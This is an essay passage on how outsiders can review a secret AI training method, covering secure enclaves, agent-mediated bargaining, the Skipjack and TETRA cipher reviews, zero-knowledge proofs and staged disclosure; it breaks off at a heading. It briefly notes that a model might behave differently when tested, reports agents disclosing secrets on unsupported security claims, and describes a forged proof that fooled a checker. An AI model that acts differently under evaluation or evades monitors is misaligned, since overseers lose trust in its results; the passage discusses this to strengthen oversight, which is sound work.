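Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still copy the recipe and send it out. Both sides therefore have to inspect the program first. This is difficult because the company's training code is part of the secret, and the evaluators may want to hide their testing code too. Trask and colleagues solve this by dividing code into small, public operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. Each side can hide how it combines these operations, and the enclave checks that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

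The agreed result can also leak secrets. If the testing program could write a report of any length, it could include the whole recipe. Ruth's company could limit the output to, say, twenty test results, each marked pass or fail. That is too little information to hold even one sentence of the recipe, but it also wouldn't show what was wrong, so the company would have to decide how much detail is worth the risk.

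Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from particular enclave designs, often by observing side effects of the computation or by getting physical access to the machine. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, whose lowest layers of software are usually closed to inspection. Trask and colleagues describe the protection as strong if the manufacturer and the computer's owner are unlikely to conspire. That assumption may be reasonable for a small company's method, but a laboratory should be more cautious if a government wants to steal its secret.

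### Pilots with real models

The first trials used material that didn't need protection. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing private data, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The partners tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process worked, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that it let the evaluators see the model's architecture, which a company might want to hide.

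In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with real secrets on both sides, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot hid the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, from the evaluators and the test questions from Google. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a local context.

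The technical report by Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, mostly covers the set-up, not how safely the model answered. It acknowledges that some of Google's code was too hard to rebuild from public operations, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The report also acknowledges that Google ran the service that signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than the design intends. The main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review, since the enclave slowed the computing by less than 5 percent.

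*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and a published Anthropic design as signs that running language models in enclaves is becoming practical. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners, and plans to use what it learns to inform voluntary standards.

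All of this concerns the use of finished models. To test a method, the reviewers would have to train models inside the enclave, which takes far more computing. The August pilot used one graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues leave large clusters to future work. Training small models is more realistic. If one training run took 200 hours on a chip that costs $4 an hour, twenty runs would cost $16,000, and a 5 percent slowdown would add $800. For a company like Ruth's, lawyers and programmers would probably cost more than the computing.

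### The NDAI model

An enclave can also run an AI agent that reads the whole method, evaluates it and retains none of it afterwards. Stephenson and colleagues proposed this in *NDAI Agreements* as a way for inventors to sell ideas. Without such an agent, an inventor shows an investor nothing, because the investor could take the idea without paying. She then gets only α₀ω, the idea's value without the investor's help, instead of its full value, ω.

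Stephenson and colleagues change the bargain in these steps:

1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into an enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the ordinary case.
2. The inventor gives her agent the idea, and the investor gives his agent a maximum budget.
3. Her agent shows the idea to his. The agents work out what it is worth and bargain over the price.
4. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time.
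5. If either agent walks away, the enclave deletes everything, and the investor learns nothing.

The investor can no longer take the idea for free, so the inventor gains by showing all of it. The paper assumes that the two agents split the benefit of a deal equally. The inventor then receives what she would have had alone plus half the gain:

α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω) = ½(1 + α₀)ω

The investor gets the rest. If the idea is worth 100 with his help and 40 without it, the gain is 60. They split that gain equally, so the inventor receives 70 and he keeps 30. Both do better than in the ordinary case, where she has 40 and he has nothing.

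The result depends on the hardware. To make theft harder, the paper divides the secret among several enclave providers, so that at least k of them would have to conspire to recover it. Let p be the chance that somebody catches the conspirators, and C the penalty for each of them. Each would gain ω/k if they succeeded, so the secret is safe as long as:

(1 − p) × ω/k ≤ p × C

With five providers, three of which would have to conspire, the paper puts p at 4.4 percent and C at $7.5 billion. It bases C on the profits a provider would lose if customers stopped trusting it. With these values, the system would protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the limit is very sensitive to them. If p were 1 percent, the limit would fall to about $230 million. The calculation covers only dishonest providers, not outside attackers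 who find a flaw in the chips.

Payment must be automatic, so that the investor cannot receive the idea and then refuse to pay. The agents must also judge value fairly well. The paper shows that a budget cap protects an investor whose agent sometimes offers too much, and describes the arrangement as robust even to large errors. But in the paper's most extreme case, where an offer can be wrong by up to twice the fair price of the best possible idea, the investor profits only if the inventor's share is below 6/11. That requires her idea to be worth less than about 9 percent of its full value without him. In the example above it was worth 40 percent, so the investor would not take part if errors could be that large.

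Stephenson and colleagues prefer full inspection to proofs about selected properties, because a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. A buyer could receive proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, assume it is a forklift and find that he has bought an elephant. A safety reviewer who tests only behaviour runs the same risk, since a model may pass every test he thought of and fail one he would have thought of had he seen the recipe.

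### Adapting the model to a safety reviewer

Stephenson and colleagues' result doesn't apply directly to Ruth, because a safety reviewer does not buy the method. The following adaptation is original to this discussion and untested. The company puts the recipe into an enclave, where an AI agent chosen by the reviewers examines it. The enclave releases only a verdict, so the recipe stays secret whatever the agent concludes.

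Let B be what a review by a trusted human is worth to the company, V what the company would lose if the secret got out, and q the chance that the human leaks it. A human review is then worth B − qV. With an enclave, the chance of a leak falls to e, but setting it up costs F, and the agent delivers only a fraction a of the human's value because it misses some problems. The enclave is the better choice when:

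(q − e)V > (1 − a)B + F

Suppose a human review is worth $400,000 and carries a 3 percent chance of a leak. A review by the agent in the enclave is worth 70 percent as much, carries a 0.5 percent chance of a leak, and costs $100,000 to set up. The enclave is better only if the secret is worth more than $8.8 million. These figures are invented, but enclaves seem to suit valuable secrets and reviewers whom the owner has little reason to trust.

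In the original bargain, an investor wants his agent to judge carefully because his own money is at stake. Without a purchase, a reviewer loses little if his agent is careless. Reviewers could show that their agent is competent by first running it on published methods with known faults.

Deletion also becomes a problem. When an investor's agent declines a deal, erasing everything protects the inventor and harms nobody, but a company that could erase an unfavourable safety verdict could keep trying until it got a favourable one. An agent that wrongly approves a dangerous method 10 percent of the time would have a 65 percent chance of approving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The enclave should therefore send every verdict to both sides and keep a signed count of attempts. That count should include unfinished attempts, because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. The company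 should also put the recipe in escrow, so that a human could examine it if the two sides disputed the agent's verdict.

### Can an AI agent recognise a secure setting?

Stephenson and colleagues' argument assumes that an inventor's agent will speak freely once the enclave makes it safe to do so. Language models cannot observe the hardware they run on, so they have to rely on what somebody tells them. *Security awareness in LLM agents* reports an experiment on how ten models from 2024 to 2026 respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored each answer from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything. Over 2,000 runs, the averages were:

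| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It was supposedly in an enclave, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but a passed check had mixed effects. Seven models revealed more than they had after an unsupported claim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. An unsupported claim was enough to make many of the models reveal more.

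The experiment did not use a real enclave or attestation. It treated disclosure as a sign that a model believed itself secure, but a model might hold back for other reasons, such as bargaining tactics. Newer models may also behave differently. In any case, the finding matters less for a safety review than for a sale, because Ruth's company doesn't need an agent to decide what to reveal. An ordinary program can check the attestation and load the complete recipe only if the check passes. The company should not let a language model make that decision, since a false claim of security might persuade it.

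### Ruth's arrangement

Ruth's company could combine the less demanding tools. It would put the encrypted recipe in escrow and send the evaluator two models, one trained with her method and one without, along with the internal activity of each model's last layer. If the written reasoning proved unreadable and the internal activity did not make up for it, the reviewers would already have an answer about that model without anyone outside the company having seen the recipe.

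If the first results looked good, the evaluator would choose settings for another twenty small training runs. The academic would then spend two days at the company's office, reading the recipe and watching the company start one of the runs. He would leave without a copy, so the draft agreement would no longer need its term about deleting the recipe after 30 days.

An enclave would probably not be worthwhile for Ruth. Her reviewer would be an academic with no ties to a competitor, and by the figures above, her secret would have to be worth more than $8.8 million to justify one. If the only person able to judge the recipe worked for a rival laboratory, the chance of him using or leaking it might be closer to 30 percent, and the enclave would pay for itself once the secret was worth about $750,000.

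## Whether a verdict on a secret method can be trusted: evidence from cryptography

Suppose Ruth's reviewers announce that her method is safe. Nobody else can inspect the method, so customers, regulators and other researchers have to decide how far to believe the reviewers. Cryptographers have argued about this problem for more than a century, because governments and companies often ask people to rely on ciphers they are not allowed to inspect.

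### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret, should need protection. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but if a cipher depends on a secret design, a leak can expose everyone who uses it until they replace their equipment.

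Secret designs also get less scrutiny. Researchers build reputations by breaking published ciphers, so if a published cipher remains unbroken for years, many capable people have probably tried and failed to break it. Secrecy can also hide deliberate weaknesses. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries while American and German intelligence agencies secretly owned it and rigged some of its products.

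Kerckhoffs's principle does not mean that Ruth should publish her method. Keeping it secret could itself be a precaution, because the method might endanger people if others used it, whereas a cipher protects people by resisting attack. But her reviewers could still ask whether their verdict would change if every AI company had the method tomorrow. If it would, the company should not tell the public that the method is safe.

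### Five experts and a classified cipher

On April 16, 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Two agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. The chip used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. To reassure the public, the President promised that respected outside experts could examine the cipher and publish their findings.

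Five experts accepted, and they published the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on July 28 (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Some had ties to the project or the government. David Maher worked at AT&T on a telephone device that used the chip, and Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government-funded laboratory.

The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and its members worked separately in between. Skipjack's designer gave them a complete description of the cipher and explained the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of people had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The panel could not repeat that work in five weeks, so it concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack.

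The panel also ran its own tests. Dorothy Denning worked at the NSA on statistical tests, with suggestions from Martin Hellman, who had clashed with the agency over academic papers. NSA staff helped to program the tests and run them on one of the agency's supercomputers. The results showed no link between the scrambled output and the key or the original message. The panel also looked for keys that gave weak protection, symmetries that would make guessing easier, and patterns in how small changes to a message affected the output, but found nothing useful to an attacker.

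The experts saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack, or that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, trying every Skipjack key would cost as much after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years as trying every DES key did in 1993.

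Finally, the reviewers concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, so in their view it satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle. The government kept the cipher secret because its design used classified techniques and because anyone who knew it could build a compatible device whose messages the police could not decrypt.

### The flaw outside the panel's verdict

The panel planned to report later on the rest of the system, parts of which the government was still designing, but that final report seems never to have appeared. Less than a year after the panel's first report, a researcher found a serious flaw in the part of the system that gave police access.

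In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that when he was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, the NSA gave him samples of a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Before two devices could communicate, each had to send a 128-bit field containing the encrypted copy of that conversation's key that the police would need. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted this field. It could not read the copy of the key, so it used a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the other data, to check the field.

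A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so someone could feed made-up fields to their own chip until it accepted one. This would take about 65,536 attempts. If they then sent the accepted field, the conversation would have Skipjack's full protection, but the police would find no usable key.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, pointed out that the flaw did not help anyone read a user's messages. The search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. NIST added that government researchers had known that users could defeat police access this way and had accepted the risk. Clipper was later abandoned, though Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway because of its cost and the danger of storing so many keys.

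The panel's opinion of the cipher was still correct, but the cipher was only one part of a system meant to let the police decrypt communications. Ruth's reviewers could make a similarly narrow judgement. They might show that a monitoring program can follow her models' reasoning, without knowing that the company plans to switch the monitor off to save money.

### What outsiders found in a day

On June 24, 1998, the NSA declassified Skipjack, an encryption algorithm that scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that, after several hours' work, they could break a 16-round version faster than by trying every key. They thought this might mean that Skipjack lacked "a conservative design with huge margins of safety".

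Five days later, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998), the same group attacked a version with all 32 rounds but without four of its 320 simple mixing operations. They soon needed to remove only three to break the cipher on a personal computer in seconds. By 1999, they had an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, describe it as only slightly faster than trying every key and explain why it does not directly apply to the full cipher.

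No practical attack on the complete cipher seems to have become public since then. So the panel has been right so far that Skipjack would resist shortcuts, but it did not tell readers how small the safety margin was. A small margin is not necessarily a mistake, because the NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed. But a bank choosing between two ciphers would want to know that removing three operations makes one of them fail.

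The panel could not have tested Skipjack against techniques that nobody outside the NSA had yet developed. Outsiders also made mistakes. Biham and colleagues note that another group published several attacks on shortened versions of Skipjack in which a later researcher found errors. Other cryptographers could correct those errors because the cipher and attacks were public. If the 1993 panel had made a similar error, hardly anyone could have caught it before 1998.

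The Skipjack review is encouraging evidence that a few outsiders can judge a secret design correctly in a few weeks. But the panel had advantages that Ruth's reviewers lack. Dozens of specialists had already attacked the cipher, and everybody agreed on what breaking it would mean, whereas researchers do not agree on how readable a model's reasoning needs to be.

### TETRA

TETRA shows what can happen when the people who see a secret design have no duty to warn its users. It is a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use worldwide. The European standards body ETSI developed it in the 1990s and published most of it, but showed its ciphers only to manufacturers and other approved parties who signed strict NDAs.

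The Dutch researchers Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels avoided those agreements by extracting the ciphers from a Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) reports five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical. The researchers spent more than a year warning manufacturers and other affected organisations before the flaws became public in July 2023.

One of the ciphers, TEA1, was weak by design. It had an 80-bit key, but a secret step reduced this to 32 bits, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of about 280 trillion. The researchers could find the key on an ordinary laptop in less than a minute. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, said that a full-strength cipher could not have met export rules. An ETSI spokeswoman said manufacturers knew about the shorter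 key and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd told the interviewer that ETSI had not told users "because the algorithms were private".

Secrecy does not explain all of the problems. Murgatroyd pointed out that the other flaws were in the radio protocol, which ETSI had published, not in the secret ciphers. Meijer and colleagues agree that researchers could have found one of the worst flaws without seeing any cipher. They suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged people from studying even its public parts. This is plausible, but the case also shows that publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it.

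ETSI at first kept its replacement ciphers secret too, on the strong recommendation of governments, but in November 2023 it decided to publish both the old and the new ciphers. Some users with sensitive traffic had already added a further layer of encryption, whose details were also confidential. In 2025, the Dutch team reported flaws in that layer as well. Their talk, summarised in Conference Intel's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting*, showed that an attacker could insert false speech into encrypted calls and replay old text messages.

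TETRA's manufacturers knew that TEA1 was weak but had a commercial reason not to tell their customers, whereas the Skipjack panel had been publicly promised that it could report its findings. This contrast supports the rule in Ruth's draft agreement that the company may redact the method but not the conclusion.

### How much a favourable verdict is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the reviewers' skill and freedom matter. Let f be the chance, before the review, that a method has a serious fault, and d the chance that the reviewers would find and report such a fault. If they report none, the remaining chance of a fault is:

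f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

Suppose a method has a 30 percent chance of being faulty before review. If the reviewers would find and report 90 percent of faults, a favourable verdict lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If they would report only 50 percent, a favourable verdict lowers it to 18 percent. Now suppose the reviewers would find 90 percent of faults, but the company can suppress half of those findings. Outsiders then hear of only 45 percent of faults, and a favourable verdict leaves a 19 percent chance that the method is faulty. Outsiders should therefore trust a favourable verdict from these reviewers slightly less than one from free reviewers who miss half of all faults.

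Outsiders can read the contract to see whether the company could have suppressed the verdict, but they can rarely measure the reviewers' skill. Ruth's company could test the reviewers on published methods with known faults and publish their score. A good score would not prove that they could spot a new kind of fault.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ruth has one red ball and one green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and secretly decides whether to swap them. He then shows them again, and Ruth says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about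 one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the balls differ without revealing which is red.

In this example, Ruth has to answer questions that she cannot predict. If she wants to publish a proof that anybody can check later, a computer has to replace the friend who asks the questions. It can derive them from a hash of the secret material, so that Ruth cannot choose easy ones.

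### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a discovery that they considered too dangerous to publish in full. They had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's traffic. No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do it in minutes. An earlier estimate of the number of qubits needed was nearly twenty times higher.

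The researchers wanted to warn people without helping attackers. A warning without evidence could look like an attempt to frighten cryptocurrency owners, so they needed a way to support their figures. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the team consulted the US government before publishing, and they urge other researchers to use the same kind of proof.

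The proof concerned a quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. The circuit added two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, which is the most expensive step in the attack. Babbush and colleagues proved that they had two such circuits:

| Limit | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (error-corrected) qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
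| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 |

They produced the proof for each circuit in these steps:

1. A public program read the secret circuit and published its hash, which committed the team to that exact circuit.
2. The program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
4. Special software recorded each step of this calculation and turned the record into a short proof that the program had finished without finding an error.

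Anybody could check the proof without seeing the circuit. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. A few hundred tests would be enough for an honest team, but a dishonest one could privately try millions of slightly different circuits until one happened to get tests it could pass. With 9,024 tests, that strategy has almost no chance of working. An error rate of 1 percent is acceptable because the attack would still usually work.

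The proof covered only point addition. To estimate how many gates the whole attack needs, Babbush and colleagues used a standard published method that repeats the addition 28 times and looks up precomputed values before each one. For the circuit with fewer gates, this gives (2,100,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28, or about 64 million gates, which is within the 70 million they announced. The proof also revealed their general approach, but earlier papers had already used it.

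### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof of an even better circuit, which did not exist. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the company exploited bugs in Google's checking program. The program did not properly validate the secret file it received, so a specially prepared file could hide resource-intensive operations from the count and use steps that no quantum computer could perform. Google's original software accepted the forged proof, which was for a supposed circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates.

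The mathematics behind the proof correctly showed that the program had accepted some secret file, but the program misreported what the file contained. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on April 15. Trail of Bits agreed that Google's scientific claims were unaffected, but until the correction, a stranger could not have told from the proof alone whether Google had the circuits. The claim of zero gates would have made any expert suspicious, but a forger who claimed a modest improvement might have fooled people for longer.

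Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, software and cryptographers. It found the bugs only because Google had published its checking program with clear instructions. If Ruth's company relies on a program to judge a secret recipe, it can keep the recipe and the test questions secret, but it should likewise publish the program and invite people to attack it before anyone trusts the result.

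### How long the secret lasted

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a full design about two months after Google's announcement, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His design uses about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and roughly 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. He released his code and tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs.

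Google's hidden figures also inspired a public contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to improve the same circuit. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that entrants had halved Google's score by July 26, where the score is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. The contest's rules made the task slightly easier than Google's, so the organisers also built a version suited to the real attack:

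| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Is the design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Contest, adapted for the real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

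Long and colleagues caution that these figures are not exactly comparable, because the groups counted resources and tested for errors in different ways. The adapted contest circuit, for example, gave the right answer on 99.8 percent of 100,000 random inputs. But anyone could now download a circuit about as good as Google's.

Craig Gidney, who had discovered Google's improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher on his blog on June 1. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he writes that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. In a paper on a different algorithm, published four months before the announcement, the team had described a more efficient way for a quantum computer to multiply. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition, so a reader only had to apply the published method to point addition.

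Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly" and gives three reasons why he would not use such a proof again. First, announcing a secret attracts attention, which in a field as small as quantum computing could greatly increase the number of people working on the problem. Second, a solution is easier to find when people know it exists. Gidney mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, criminals can learn from a public proof exactly whom to threaten for the details.

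His argument is persuasive for public announcements of results that other specialists could soon reproduce. It is weaker for a proof shown privately to a reviewer, which doesn't draw public attention or tell criminals who holds the secret. Google's earlier paper also made its secret unusually easy to guess, so a more original idea might have stayed secret longer. The value of two months of secrecy depends on how quickly people can defend themselves. A software company can often fix a bug in that time, but Google expects to need until 2029 to replace its own vulnerable cryptography.

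Ruth should take the warning seriously. Announcing "We can prove that we train reasoning models ten times more cheaply" would strongly encourage her competitors to work on the problem, and they have far more staff and computers than the contest's entrants. If she needs such a proof, she should show it only to the reviewers, and to customers who have signed an NDA.

### Who got the credit

Google kept credit for its result even though it withheld the design. Schrottenloher names Google's paper in his abstract and presents his own work as a way to achieve similar results. The contest organisers used Google's score as the score that entrants had to beat. The published hashes also show that the team had its circuits by March 2026. The hashes cannot confirm Gidney's recollection that he made the discovery about a year before his blog post, because nobody outside the company had a record from then.

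But Schrottenloher received credit for the first published design, which other people can study and improve. He credited the main idea to the earlier paper on multiplication, so Google's researchers also received some recognition for work they had published openly. Gidney also congratulated Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits on finding the bugs. The contest publicly recorded every accepted improvement, which let more than a hundred contributors claim credit for their own work.

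Trail of Bits observes that papers detailed enough for others to reproduce usually have the greatest influence. A researcher who relies on a zero-knowledge proof may therefore protect her claim to have been first but receive fewer citations later. Nobody seems to have measured this loss. A researcher who plans to publish within a few months would probably lose little, but one who keeps the method secret for years would be in much the same position as the mathematicians at GCHQ.

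### What Ruth could prove

Google's claim suited a zero-knowledge proof because a program could check every part of it. Each addition has one right answer, and anyone can count qubits and gates. Some claims about Ruth's method are like this, but the most important ones are not:

| Claim | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The models that the evaluators tested came from the recipe with this hash | Yes, if it can check the whole training run |
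| Training a model to a stated test score took a tenth of the usual computing | Yes, once both sides agree on the score and what counts as usual |
| A named monitoring program caught 95 percent of planted misbehaviour in 2,000 tests | Yes, but only for that program and those tests |
| People can follow the models' written working | Only indirectly, for example by checking whether another model can predict the answer from the working |
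| Larger models trained this way will be just as easy to supervise | No, because nobody has trained them yet |
| Nobody could adapt the method to cause serious harm | No, because no list of tests covers every possible use |

A proof of the first claim would be especially useful to Ruth because it would show that the evaluators' models were made with the academic's recipe.

Random tests are also much less reassuring about safety than about arithmetic. A model that misbehaved once in a million conversations would have a 99 percent chance of passing 9,024 random tests. With a million conversations a day, it would misbehave about once a day. Unlike a quantum circuit, a model might also behave differently when it is being tested, or misbehave only when it recognises an unusual opportunity, which random tests may never include.

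A proof can therefore support a verdict on Ruth's method, but reviewers would still have to decide which tests matter, whether 95 percent is good enough and what might change in larger models.

### Zero-knowledge audits of AI models

Researchers have begun to build zero-knowledge proofs for AI, mostly to show that a company used the model it claimed to use. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang introduced zkLLM, which proves that a particular language model produced a particular output without revealing the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing one proof took up to 15 minutes on a graphics chip, while the model would need seconds at most to produce the output.

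At that speed, proving the results of 2,000 short tests would take 500 hours. A chip that costs $4 an hour could do it for $2,000, which Ruth's company could easily afford. Long chains of reasoning would cost more. The proof would also show only what the model wrote, so somebody would still have to judge whether it was understandable.

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. Kaizen, another 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, with only 16 images per step. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to prove, and a useful language model has at least a hundred times as many parameters. Proving has probably become faster since, but it would have to be vastly faster than this before Ruth could prove a realistic training run.

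In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, published the same year, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed what a full audit might look like. A company publishes hashes of its training data and finished model, with a proof that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can then ask questions, such as whether the data included certain copyrighted works, and receive answers with proofs. The researchers made this work for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Their system hides the data and the weights but reveals the model's architecture.

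This would need changes to suit Ruth, because her secret is the training procedure. In proofs of training, the procedure is usually public and only the data and weights are secret. She could treat the procedure as a secret input to a public program, as Google did with its circuits, but such general-purpose systems tend to be slower still. For now, a secure enclave is far more practical, because it barely slows the computation.

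### A verdict that others can check later

Since Ruth cannot prove most of what matters, her reviewers should publish enough about their work for outsiders to judge it. The Skipjack panel did this fairly well. Its members named themselves, gave the dates of their work, described their tests and admitted how much they had relied on the NSA. They could also have described the weakest point they found and how close it came to failing.

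Ruth's reviewers could say how many hours they spent, which models they tested and what they accepted on the company's word. They should give the worst result as well as the average, and list the questions they did not examine, such as what happens in much larger models. As Kerckhoffs's principle suggests, they should also say whether their verdict would still hold if the recipe became public.

The verdict should include the hash of the recipe. If the company publishes the recipe years later, anyone can confirm that it is the version the reviewers saw and look for what they missed. Reviewers who know this may happen have good reason to be careful.

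## Releasing a method in stages: evidence from biosecurity

After the reviewers give their verdict, Ruth's company can publish everything, nothing or something in between. One option in between is staged disclosure, which means releasing a result in parts, to widening groups of people or after set delays. Biologists have tried it more often than AI researchers have, because some of their results could help somebody start an epidemic.

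A staged release involves four choices:

- **What to hold back.** This should be the part that would save a malicious reader the most work. Leaving out something that a competent reader could fill in within a week costs the author credit and protects nobody.
- **From whom.** The author can withhold it from everyone, or use managed access, which means giving sensitive material only to applicants who pass a check.
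- **For how long.** A fixed date is easy to enforce. An event, such as the arrival of a working defence, fits the danger better but may never happen.
- **Who decides.** It could be the author, a journal, a funder, a government or an independent committee.

A working paper from RAND, a US research institute, offers a procedure for deciding when to pause, limit or modify a release. In most of the following cases, people made these decisions as they went along.

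### The H5N1 papers

In August 2011, two teams submitted papers on the bird flu virus H5N1, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to *Nature*. Both teams had made the virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread from one person to another.

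The US government had funded both studies, but the review that mattered came after the work was finished. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta in September, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, examined the papers in October. In December it voted unanimously that the journals should publish them only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Approved researchers would receive the full versions. The board had no legal power to enforce its recommendations.

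Nobody had a system for choosing the approved researchers or sending them the details, and US laws on exports and freedom of information made one hard to build quickly. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and on March 30 the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Fouchier also had to get a Dutch export licence, and *Science* published his paper in June.

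Competition may have contributed to the late review, but the evidence is weak. Fouchier may have announced his result early at a conference to put his claim on record, or because he thought the news was urgent. Authorship probably mattered less. The redacted papers would still have carried both teams' names and main findings in leading journals, so lost credit does not explain the opposition to redaction. Much of the argument was about which governments and laboratories would get the details. The board's chair said it did not want to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

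In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. While they all kept to it, none could use it to overtake the others, but Ruth's competitors have not agreed to pause.

### The botulinum toxin report

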